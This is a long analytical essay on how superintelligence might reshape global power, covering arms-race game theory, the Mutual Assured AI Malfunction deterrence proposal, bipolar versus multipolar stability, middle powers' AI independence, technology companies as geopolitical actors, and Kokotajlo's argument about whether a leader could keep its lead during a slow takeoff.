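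The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for being the only country to race. If it were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival wouldn't race before holding back became the better choice. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they count the risks of war, loss of control and dictatorship, while people who want to race generally put a high value on winning.

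Their numerical example shows how a cautious government could still race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build it, but would hold back if inspections cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent. On these numbers, the disagreement is mostly about whether inspections could do that.

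### How proponents of racing respond

Aschenbrenner's essay predates *The Manhattan Trap* by six months but contains answers to much of it. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because cheating would be too rewarding. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so either side would have gained little by secretly building a few more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat could gain an overwhelming advantage. If a few months are enough to gain a decisive lead, inspectors would also have to detect cheating within weeks.

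Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that a superintelligence project would be easy to see because it would need the largest data centres. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites, or with much less computing power. Their case for inspections is therefore strongest for AI that takes a lot of computing power to train, and would need revising if that requirement fell sharply.

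Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be terrible for safety. He wants the United States to be about two years ahead rather than two months, so that it has time to pause for, say, six months and check that its AI is under control. Under his plan, once its victory is certain, the United States would offer China and others a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and they would agree not to build dangerous systems. He hopes this would also prevent a last-ditch attack.

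Rivals would receive that offer just when they had become sure of losing, which is also when they would be most tempted to strike. They would have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner says that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially. His plan also needs a lead several times longer than the four to seven months the AI Futures Project estimates.

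*AI 2027* takes retaliation more seriously, but assumes that it stays limited. After the theft, the United States launches cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. These do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a heavily protected site. Both countries also reposition forces around Taiwan. But Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that a real race would end in war, a deal or the follower's "effective surrender". War or surrender could leave one country dominant, so the objection that rivals will resist doesn't refute the single-winner view, though it makes a peaceful single winner less plausible. Other writers think the threat of sabotage could deter both sides from seeking dominance at all.

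### Little time for states to adapt

The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts from March to December 2027. Members of the US House of Representatives elected in November 2026 serve from January 2027 to January 2029, so voters could not replace them during the takeoff. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain, decides that it would be premature, and instead adds security requirements to the company's contract, too late to prevent the theft. A few officials and company leaders later make the decision that determines the scenario's outcome.

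Haste also gives governments a reason to bypass their own institutions. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a character in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), who imagines two rival states with electronic brains planning their defence. If parliament stops to debate a loan the brain has requested, the other side can gain the lead, so parliament eventually loses its say. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect a race to proceed quickly and secretly, without public input. A state could emerge from such a race as the world's strongest without being an AI-state in the full sense, because its legislature would no longer control the government's AI.

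Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend a different future from the one they predicted. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is meant to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, partly because governments would otherwise have too little time to work out their policies.

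Takeoff might also last that long without a plan. Lifland's median estimate of the time between the automation of coding and superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a one in five chance that it will take ten years or more, which would be the kind of slow takeoff that AI-states would need.

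## The view that two AI powers would hold each other in check

Several powers could survive even a fast takeoff if the countries closest to superintelligence could stop each other from dominating. Many people expect the United States and China to hold each other in check this way, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

The United States and China are already well ahead of everyone else in AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". He counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries had the remaining 10 percent. Segal thinks middle powers such as India and Japan will never catch up if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. But by his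 figures the United States also has five times as much computing power as China, so China could be either a second great power or just the largest of the followers.

### Whether two powers are steadier than several

In a 1964 essay, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with several. One of his reasons was that each power has only one serious rival to watch. Five powers have ten relationships among them instead of one. But a single rival country can contain many AI projects. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, reports that at least a dozen American labs were developing frontier models, some of them at several sites.

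Waltz also thought that allies matter less when there are only two great powers. In 1914 Germany felt it couldn't let Austria-Hungary collapse, so a quarrel in the Balkans became a European war. The Soviet Union broke with China around 1960 and remained a superpower. AI weakens this argument because most of the best AI chips come from Taiwan, where factories make them with Dutch machines. A superpower that lost access to the factories or the machines might be unable to build the next generation of AI.

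His remaining reason was that two powers are less likely to misjudge each other. As Waltz (2000) later put it, uncertainties about relative strength "multiply as numbers grow". But even a single rival's AI is hard to assess. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Segal adds that the leading labs understand their technology better than governments do, so a government could also misjudge its own country's strength.

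Waltz saw overreaction as the typical danger of a two-power world, and considered it less serious than miscalculation because it would lead to wasted money and small wars rather than a great one. Overreaction may not be the lesser danger with AI, since a state could attack a nuclear-armed rival over a harmless project.

The historical evidence that two powers would hold each other in check is also thin. The Cold War is the only long modern example of a two-power world, and both sides had nuclear weapons, so the peace may have had more to do with the weapons than with the number of powers. Some scholars think a world with several powers is safer than one with two.

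### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying practically all of its rival's weapons in a first strike, or by building a near-perfect defence against them.

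A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If it takes 1,000 steps, each of which works 99.9 percent of the time, and a single failure lets a warhead through, the attack succeeds only 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step it succeeds 90 percent of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city. A superintelligent planner might do better, but its government would have to risk its cities on an untested estimate.

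The other side can also respond by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random and finding new ways to deliver them. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States and Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

North Korea shows how much protection even a small nuclear arsenal gives. It has 7 percent of America's population and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not gotten it to stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear confrontation to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid a higher risk of disaster. An AI-enabled country might still seize territory that its rival didn't consider vital, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh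 with the help of drones.

Fearon's argument against conquest by one AI power is strong, but it doesn't show that there would be exactly two powers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and by Fearon's reasoning a secure arsenal would protect any of them from invasion. They could still fall so far behind economically that they no longer counted as great powers.

Both governments would also have to believe that they hold each other in check. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack to prevent the loss.

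### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed using this fear as a deterrent. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, each side could disable the other's attempt to dominate the world through AI, so neither would try.

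Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner that a country that alone had superintelligence might overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. But they argue that those rivals could interfere while the project was still under way, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, on companies with weak security, and on fragile supply chains for chips. Interference could range from covert disruption to physical attack.

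The main red line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They also want rivals to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, keep data centres away from cities and let each other verify what those data centres are doing.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurs the two, and a defender of the paper conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer. The difference matters because governments might sabotage each other's AI without making any of the agreements meant to limit the sabotage.

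For MAIM to keep the peace, four conditions have to hold:

- Each country can see what the other's AI projects are doing.
- Both can recognise when a project crosses a red line.
- The threat to respond is believable, and the response stays limited.
- There is enough time to detect the project, decide what to do and act before it succeeds.

Even if all four hold, the threat may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, objected that a country that halts its AI project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. Suppose that, compared with holding back, a successful bid for dominance leaves a country better off by *G*, a sabotaged bid leaves it worse off by *C*, and the chance that sabotage works is *s*. A bid is worth making if (1 − *s*)*G* is greater than *sC*. If *G* is 10 and *C* is 1, sabotage has to work more than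 91 percent of the time to deter. If *C* is zero, the bid is worth making even if sabotage works 99 percent of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings, and it would have to fear more severe measures later. Those measures would raise *C*, but they would do so by raising the risk of war.

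#### Red lines

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step seems worth a war. Automating AI research poses the same problem. If AI does half of a lab's research one year, 90 percent the next and 99 percent the year after, a rival has to decide which level is close enough to recursive self-improvement to justify a war.

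Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. They point out that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable", and that governments can explain over time what they won't accept. Their best example is that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as the American power grid, with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where that line is.

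But if fear of nuclear retaliation keeps China from disabling the power grid, it might also keep China from disabling an American data centre. Wildeford and Delaney make this objection and suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

#### Escalation

Milder retaliation might not deter a saboteur. Mueller notes that a country losing the AI race could be glad to lose its own weaker AI project in exchange for destroying the leader's. Threatening to sabotage that project in return would therefore do little to protect the leader, which would have to threaten something worse.

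Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could carry out MAIM, arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Disrupting one frontier project might take far less, at least while such projects depend on a few huge sites.

He worries more that MAIM would lock in a threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce it. They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for problems it didn't create. But they also expect international norms to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which would make a mistaken attack easier to order.

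A third country could upset the balance between two AI powers. Hendrycks and Khoja, like Turchin and Denkenberger, worry that Russia might choose war if it fell hopelessly behind.

China might also choose not to sabotage anyone. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach general AI first, then copy the results and try to put them to better use. It would then have good reason to spy on American labs but little reason to damage them. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft could keep two powers roughly level without either attacking the other.

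### How the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds up

Cold War treaties limited things each side could count, such as missile silos and bombers. Chips and data centres can also be counted, but Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that they are unreliable measures of progress. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would need to see so many of a country's military and economic secrets that the country might refuse to let them in.

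With poor information, a country might miss a project that is about to succeed, or attack one that poses no threat. Suppose an intelligence agency reviews each of a dozen labs every month, and each review has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 76 percent. The agency would presumably investigate before anyone ordered an attack, but that would take time.

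Secrecy makes nuclear deterrence more stable by keeping submarines safe from attack, but it makes MAIM less stable because a state can't tell whether to stop a rival's secret AI project. Spying could help, but Arnold notes that the same spies could steal what they find, and that each government would have reason to feed the other false information.

MAIM also differs from MAD in that it requires each country's AI to remain vulnerable so that the other can stop it, whereas MAD requires each country's weapons to survive a first strike so that it can retaliate. Mazarr says this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, in which peace came from the futility of striking first. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Sabotage might therefore only delay a country's AI, and the attacker would have to be ready to repeat the attack.

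The Cold War stalemate lasted partly because a country that could already destroy its rival's main cities gained little from more warheads. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for AI. A lead of, say, six months also matters more as progress accelerates, so a balance that is stable one year may not be stable the next.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison irrelevant because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. It therefore needs neither a secure second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. The closest example they give is American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They hope MAIM will prevent a dangerous race only "for some years", until countries can agree on something easier to verify. That aim is easier to defend than a permanent balance, but it means that MAIM alone can't keep two powers in place indefinitely.

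### How takeoff speed affects the balance

MAIM can work only if a country can detect a rival's project and disable it in less time than the rival needs to get from the red line to superintelligence. Suppose detection takes three months, and deciding and acting take one more. The country would have eight months to spare if the rival needed a year, but a rival that needed only one month would reach superintelligence two months before its project was detected.

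Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with David Abecassis mainly about how quickly a recursion could produce superintelligence. Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it could happen within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. The AI Futures Project's central forecasts put superintelligence a year or two after AI automates coding, which fits their reply better. But coding is only part of AI research, so some of that time would pass before a project crossed Hendrycks and Khoja's red line.

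A very fast takeoff would also encourage each side to strike first. A government that expected its rival to attack at the first sign of a breakthrough would have a reason to attack first. Its rival could reason the same way, and neither would have time to check whether it was right.

Slower progress gives governments more time but makes the red line harder to see. It may also make sabotage unnecessary. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and to reach some fields long before others, with no single moment when one country could dominate. MAIM is therefore most useful when takeoff is fast enough for a lead to become dangerous but slow enough for a rival to stop it.

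Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be more stable, because the greatest danger lies in a long period when countries can't tell how close their rivals are to general AI. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety to keep up. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and Brundage's gives a reason to doubt that competitors would stay open.

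Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect those projects so well that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient American AI industry. MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If superintelligence would let one country dominate, well-protected data centres would help the leader finish building it, but otherwise they would remove a temptation to start a war.

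If MAIM worked, it would slow takeoff by deterring countries from fully automating AI research. Governments could then have the years they need to become AI-states, even if the technology would have allowed a much faster change. But both countries would have to give up a chance of winning, and Wildeford and Delaney think the United States may not be willing to.

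## The view that many states and companies would share power

A standoff between two AI powers lasts only as long as everyone else stays behind. People who expect a multipolar order think that other countries will catch up, or that they can share power without catching up.

Scholars disagree about whether the world now has one leading power, two, several or none, as the Munich Security Conference notes. Under one definition in the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a system is unipolar if one state holds half of the world's power resources, bipolar if two states hold half between them, and multipolar if it takes three or more. By AI chips alone the world would be unipolar, since the United States has about three quarters of the computing capacity that Segal counts. Using broader measures of power, the Stimson Center finds "unbalanced multipolarity", in which a few states lead but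 middle powers are gaining. The case for a multipolar AI world therefore depends on how much of a country's power comes from being at the frontier of AI.

### Why wide use might matter more than invention

It is hard to keep an invention to oneself. Britain banned the export of textile machinery until 1843, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned how the machines worked during his apprenticeship, emigrated to the United States and helped build a cotton mill there from memory. AI can spread faster, because researchers change employers and a company that has published an open-weight model can't take back the copies.

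The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks invention matters less than people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Such a technology, like electricity, can be used in many industries, but it does little for growth at first because firms have to reorganise their work around it. According to the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), factories at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power.

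One of Ding's cases is the competition between Germany and the United States from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led in the most advanced science, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts. A machine that cut identical parts for rifles could be adapted to make them for sewing machines, and later for bicycles and cars, so an improvement in one trade soon reached others. The United States also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who worked to common standards and could carry their skills between industries. Ding argues that this broad supply of competent engineers mattered more than having the best scientists.

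A country that copies a technology can gain more from it than the country that invented it. Suppose a technology raises output by 30 percent wherever firms adopt it. If the inventor uses it in only 5 percent of its economy, its total output rises by 1.5 percent, while a country that copies it and uses it in half of its economy gains 15 percent.

This helps explain how a country without a frontier AI company could still become a great power, but not how many countries would. In Ding's American case, one country pulled ahead of the rest. People who agree that wide use is decisive also disagree about which countries are good at it. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than its research output suggests. The experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) expected China to produce fewer breakthroughs than the United States but thought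 it might be better at putting AI into its workflows and weapons.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls Ding's account "apolitical" in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). Politics can interfere with diffusion. Britain's export ban failed partly because one man could memorize the designs and take them abroad, but no one could memorize everything needed to build a chip factory.

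The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even where nobody obstructs it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates the stages they describe with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. If diffusion takes 20 years, a six-month lead in building models is less than 3 percent of that time.

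Armies may also be slow to adopt AI. Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

One objection is that AI has already spread quickly. Pruet and colleagues estimate that about one person in ten uses large AI models, though few people had tried them before late 2022. But asking a chatbot for help with a letter requires much less change than reorganising a tax office. A better objection is that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and then teach the staff to use it, whereas machine tools couldn't train mechanics or redesign a factory. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that human organisations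 slow the spread of AI in areas where safety matters, but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology has.

A country might also gain a military advantage long before AI has changed how most of its economy works. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and submarines designed to remain hard to detect for decades might be easy to find. That would take only one research programme and one navy. Ding's argument is therefore stronger for economic power than for a military lead that comes from automated research.

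### Middle powers and independent AI

A country has AI if its offices, firms and armed forces can use capable models, but its AI is independent only if it could keep using, repairing and replacing those models after a foreign government or company cut it off. Segal reports that the Gulf states, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union hope for an advantage in at least one of the things AI needs, such as chips, energy, data centres or skilled people. Most of them would still depend on foreign suppliers for the rest.

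The United Arab Emirates has money, land and energy. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 is building the site, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are due to operate it with chips from a third, Nvidia. The chips need an American export licence, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. The country also develops its own models, though not always from scratch. K2 Think, which G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025, builds on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

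France controls more of what it needs. The Paris company Mistral trains its own models and publishes the weights of many of them. Nuclear power supplies about two thirds of the country's electricity. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment, much of it from abroad. Mistral then announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips. French engineers can train and run a model there without asking an American AI company, but they still depend on an American supplier for replacement chips.

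India has many engineers, the resource Ding gives the most weight. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, and by 2025 the programme was offering start-ups and researchers subsidised access to more than 34,000 chips. The government chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build a national language model, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented two, the larger with 105 billion parameters. India owns the models and can adapt them to Indian languages, but like France it imports the chips.

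A country's independence depends partly on how long it could manage without foreign suppliers. If the United States stopped all exports tomorrow, the chips already in France and India would keep working for years, and so would any open-weight models those countries had downloaded. But a foreign company could cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers the same day. Segal warns that companies could do this to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or what people may post online. Even a country with its own chips and models would fall behind without new ones. If the best models doubled in capability every year, those available after three years would be eight times as capable as the best ones at the start.

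Pavel and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The three national programmes suggest that advanced chips are such a chokepoint. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* describes how states now use export controls, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms to gain control over what AI depends on, partly because a small number of private firms hold so much of it. These measures could make a few countries more independent while making it harder for others to become so.

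A country that rents its AI could still become an AI-state by running its ministries on foreign models, but it would be a poor candidate for a great power because its supplier could threaten to cut it off in a crisis. Having two suppliers helps, because each has a reason to be more generous than the other. The Emirates, for example, already combine American chips with a Chinese model.

A small population also limits a state's military power. The Stimson Center notes that Qatar, with about 300,000 citizens, could not field a large army however rich it became. AI might loosen that limit for small, wealthy states if machines did most of the fighting, but these states would still need factories to replace the machines they lost.

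### Companies as powers

Private companies own most of the AI that middle powers rent. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that the largest technology companies have become geopolitical powers, and calls the result a "technopolar" world. One example in his *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without orders from any court or legislature, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used.

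The war in Ukraine is a stronger example, because it involved an army. In 2022 Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and that the Pentagon couldn't change his mind.

AI adds to this power because companies pay for most of the research. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much.

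Bremmer concedes the main opposing point, that the companies' servers, data centres, money and staff are all on territory that states control. A state can tax a company, search its offices, block a merger or arrest its managers. The company needs the state's courts to enforce its contracts and the state's police to guard its buildings. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations at Harvard, expected states to prevail in his reply to Bremmer. In the extract in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he notes that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945, because national groups still want the security and autonomy of governing themselves.

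A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon from late 2025 into 2026 showed how each side depends on the other. They disagreed about using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Segal adds that American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran at the time, so the government evidently still found the product useful even while punishing the company.

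Courts, territory and force give states the advantage in an open conflict with companies, if states are willing to use them. These advantages matter less when company leaders influence the government from inside. By 2025 Bremmer, the best-known advocate of the technopolar view, thought some technology leaders had gone from trying to escape the American state to trying to capture it. He now describes two poles, an "increasingly technopolar" United States and a China whose companies serve the Communist Party, with everyone else caught between them. He no longer expects companies to produce a world of many independent powers, though they may change who governs one of the two largest.

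### Whether more powers would keep the peace

Suppose several states end up with independent AI. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, thought wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers to many. Their first reason is that more powers have more kinds of ties with one another, so an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. For example, an AI power might compete with a neighbour over territory but rely on it for chips. With only two camps, every conflict has the same two sides, and each comes to see the other as the enemy.

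Their second reason is that each power has to divide its attention among its rivals. If a government divides it equally, a single rival gets all of it, each of four rivals gets 25 percent, and each of nine gets 11 percent. Deutsch and Singer thought an arms race needs some minimum share of each side's attention. If that minimum were 30 percent, no pair would reach it in a world of five powers that divided their attention equally. Real governments don't divide their attention equally, though. Before 1914 the British navy worried about Germany far more than about Austria-Hungary.

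AI could weaken the second argument, because a government with enough computing power could watch every rival closely at once. Its leaders would still have limited time, but its arms programmes might be able to proceed without their attention. Deutsch and Singer say in a note that their argument leaves out radical changes in the effectiveness of weapons, and advanced AI might well bring such a change.

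The simplest argument against having many powers is that more powers make more pairs that could go to war. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* powers, so ten powers make 45 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year would be 1 percent with two powers and nearly 10 percent with five, which make ten pairs. For five powers to be as safe as two, ties between them would have to cut the yearly risk for each pair to about 0.1 percent. If Waltz is right about miscalculation, the risk for each pair might even go up.

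Wayman's results in *Bipolarity and War* partly support both sides. He measures separately how many states hold most of the power and how tightly states cluster into hostile blocs, and compares each with records of wars between 1816 and 1965. When two states held most of the power, wars tended to be smaller. Tight blocs were associated with more war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but not in the nineteenth. His twentieth-century results suggest that the safest arrangement would be two dominant powers with loose blocs, and he thinks Europe was moving towards that by the early 1970s.

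Other evidence on whether multipolar periods have more wars is mixed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, when there were several great powers, according to India's World. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly in the 46 years that followed. At the earlier rate of one war every 16 years, a gap that long would happen by chance only about 6 percent of the time, though nuclear weapons may explain it. The Stimson Center agrees that wars are more common in multipolar periods, but says the additional wars are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts. Scholars also disagree on how to classify the cases. Three analyses put 1919 into three different categories.

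If Wayman is right about blocs, the middle powers could make an AI standoff safer without becoming great powers. Countries that buy chips from one side and use models from the other give both sides something to lose. Export controls and bans that force these countries to choose a side would remove those ties and leave two closed blocs.

### The least careful of many actors

A multipolar order relies on many AIs to keep one another in check. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also favour spreading AI widely. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan sums up their advice to governments as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience here means preparing to limit the damage from accidents and attacks instead of relying on preventing every one.

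Critics expect such accidents to be more likely when there are many actors. If each developer had an independent 2 percent chance of releasing something disastrous, the chance of at least one disastrous release would be about 4 percent with two developers and 33 percent with 20. Competition could also raise each developer's risk. If five companies plan to test a new model for six months and a sixth tests for only one month and releases first, the others may shorten their tests to keep their customers.

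In one scenario from CFG's *The future of AI*, even a fairly careful developer can't contain the risk. A leading company builds a powerful AI agent in 2027. Rivals hire away its researchers, and within four months an open-weight company has a model about as good. The open-weight company worries about misuse, so it withholds some of the software and adds safeguards that are hard to remove, but outsiders remove them by December. Criminals use the unrestricted versions for a wave of automated hacking that overwhelms small companies and local governments, and nobody can withdraw the model.

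The story is invented and doesn't end in collapse. Companies and governments build better defences, as advocates of resilience would hope. But the United States, the European Union and China also ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which makes it harder for other countries to obtain advanced AI without depending on its developers. Deutsch and Singer also doubted that a balance among many powers could last for ever. In a note, they cite the city-states of Italy, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to ten by 1527.

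## Does a slow takeoff stop one state from pulling ahead?

Slow change doesn't guarantee that many powers will survive. Italy's city-states, for example, absorbed one another over more than two centuries. A takeoff lasting years would give the leader time to build on its lead, even if it also gave followers enough time to copy whatever the leader invents, as people who expect AI-states think it would.

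In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that the leader could still win. He later found a mistake in his argument, and correcting it clarifies what would protect the followers.

### How faster progress shortens the lead a state needs

Kokotajlo reasoned that if a 30-year lead was once enough to conquer the world, a three-year lead would be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead if it were 100 times faster. Leads that long are common in technology, but the leader would also have to keep its lead through the few years of takeoff.

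To show how much difference 30 years can make, he uses the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have outrated the entire world of 1910 by about 400 points.

The guess is open to dispute. Germany in 1939 depended on imported oil, ore and rubber, so if it had been sent back to 1910, its army might have run out of fuel before it found new supplies. Even a lead of several decades doesn't always bring control. The United States had such a lead over the Taliban in 2001, and 20 years later it withdrew from Afghanistan with the Taliban back in power.

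Kokotajlo thought the leader could keep its lead because leaks and spying depend on people, who won't leak secrets ten times as often just because research goes ten times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also thought the leader wouldn't have to sell its inventions to survive, since investors already support AI companies through years of losses. He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early in takeoff, with the front-runner a year ahead of its nearest rival.

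In his story, leaks then cut that lead to six months, which he says would equal 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only five to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### The mistake

Kokotajlo later withdrew his argument that the leader could keep its lead. He had confused a lead in ideas (how many discoveries the leader has that its rivals lack) with a lead in time (how long the rivals need to catch up).

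Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows. A follower needs three years to gain that many, so the leader is three years ahead. Suppose also that dominance requires a 30-year lead. If progress speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, the follower can make up the 300 ideas in 0.3 years, but the lead needed for dominance also falls tenfold, to three years. The leader has a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the speedup.

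If the lead is counted in ideas, the leader has 300 secrets in both cases and needs 3,000. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He explained this with a simple model. Each project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use, and decides whether to publish or hoard each idea. If every project hoards everything, the leader's lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

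The result changes if the leader produces only 10 percent of its ideas in-house and gets the rest from public research. Most of the acceleration then helps both the leader and the follower. Suppose the leader gains 900 public ideas in a year and 100 of its own, while the follower gains the same 900 and finds 90 of its own. The lead grows from 300 ideas to 310, but at that rate the follower gains 310 ideas in less than four months.

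The followers in this example are safe because most progress is public. If every serious project stopped publishing, a three-year lead would stay at three years while the lead needed for dominance fell to three years or less, and Kokotajlo's original conclusion would hold.

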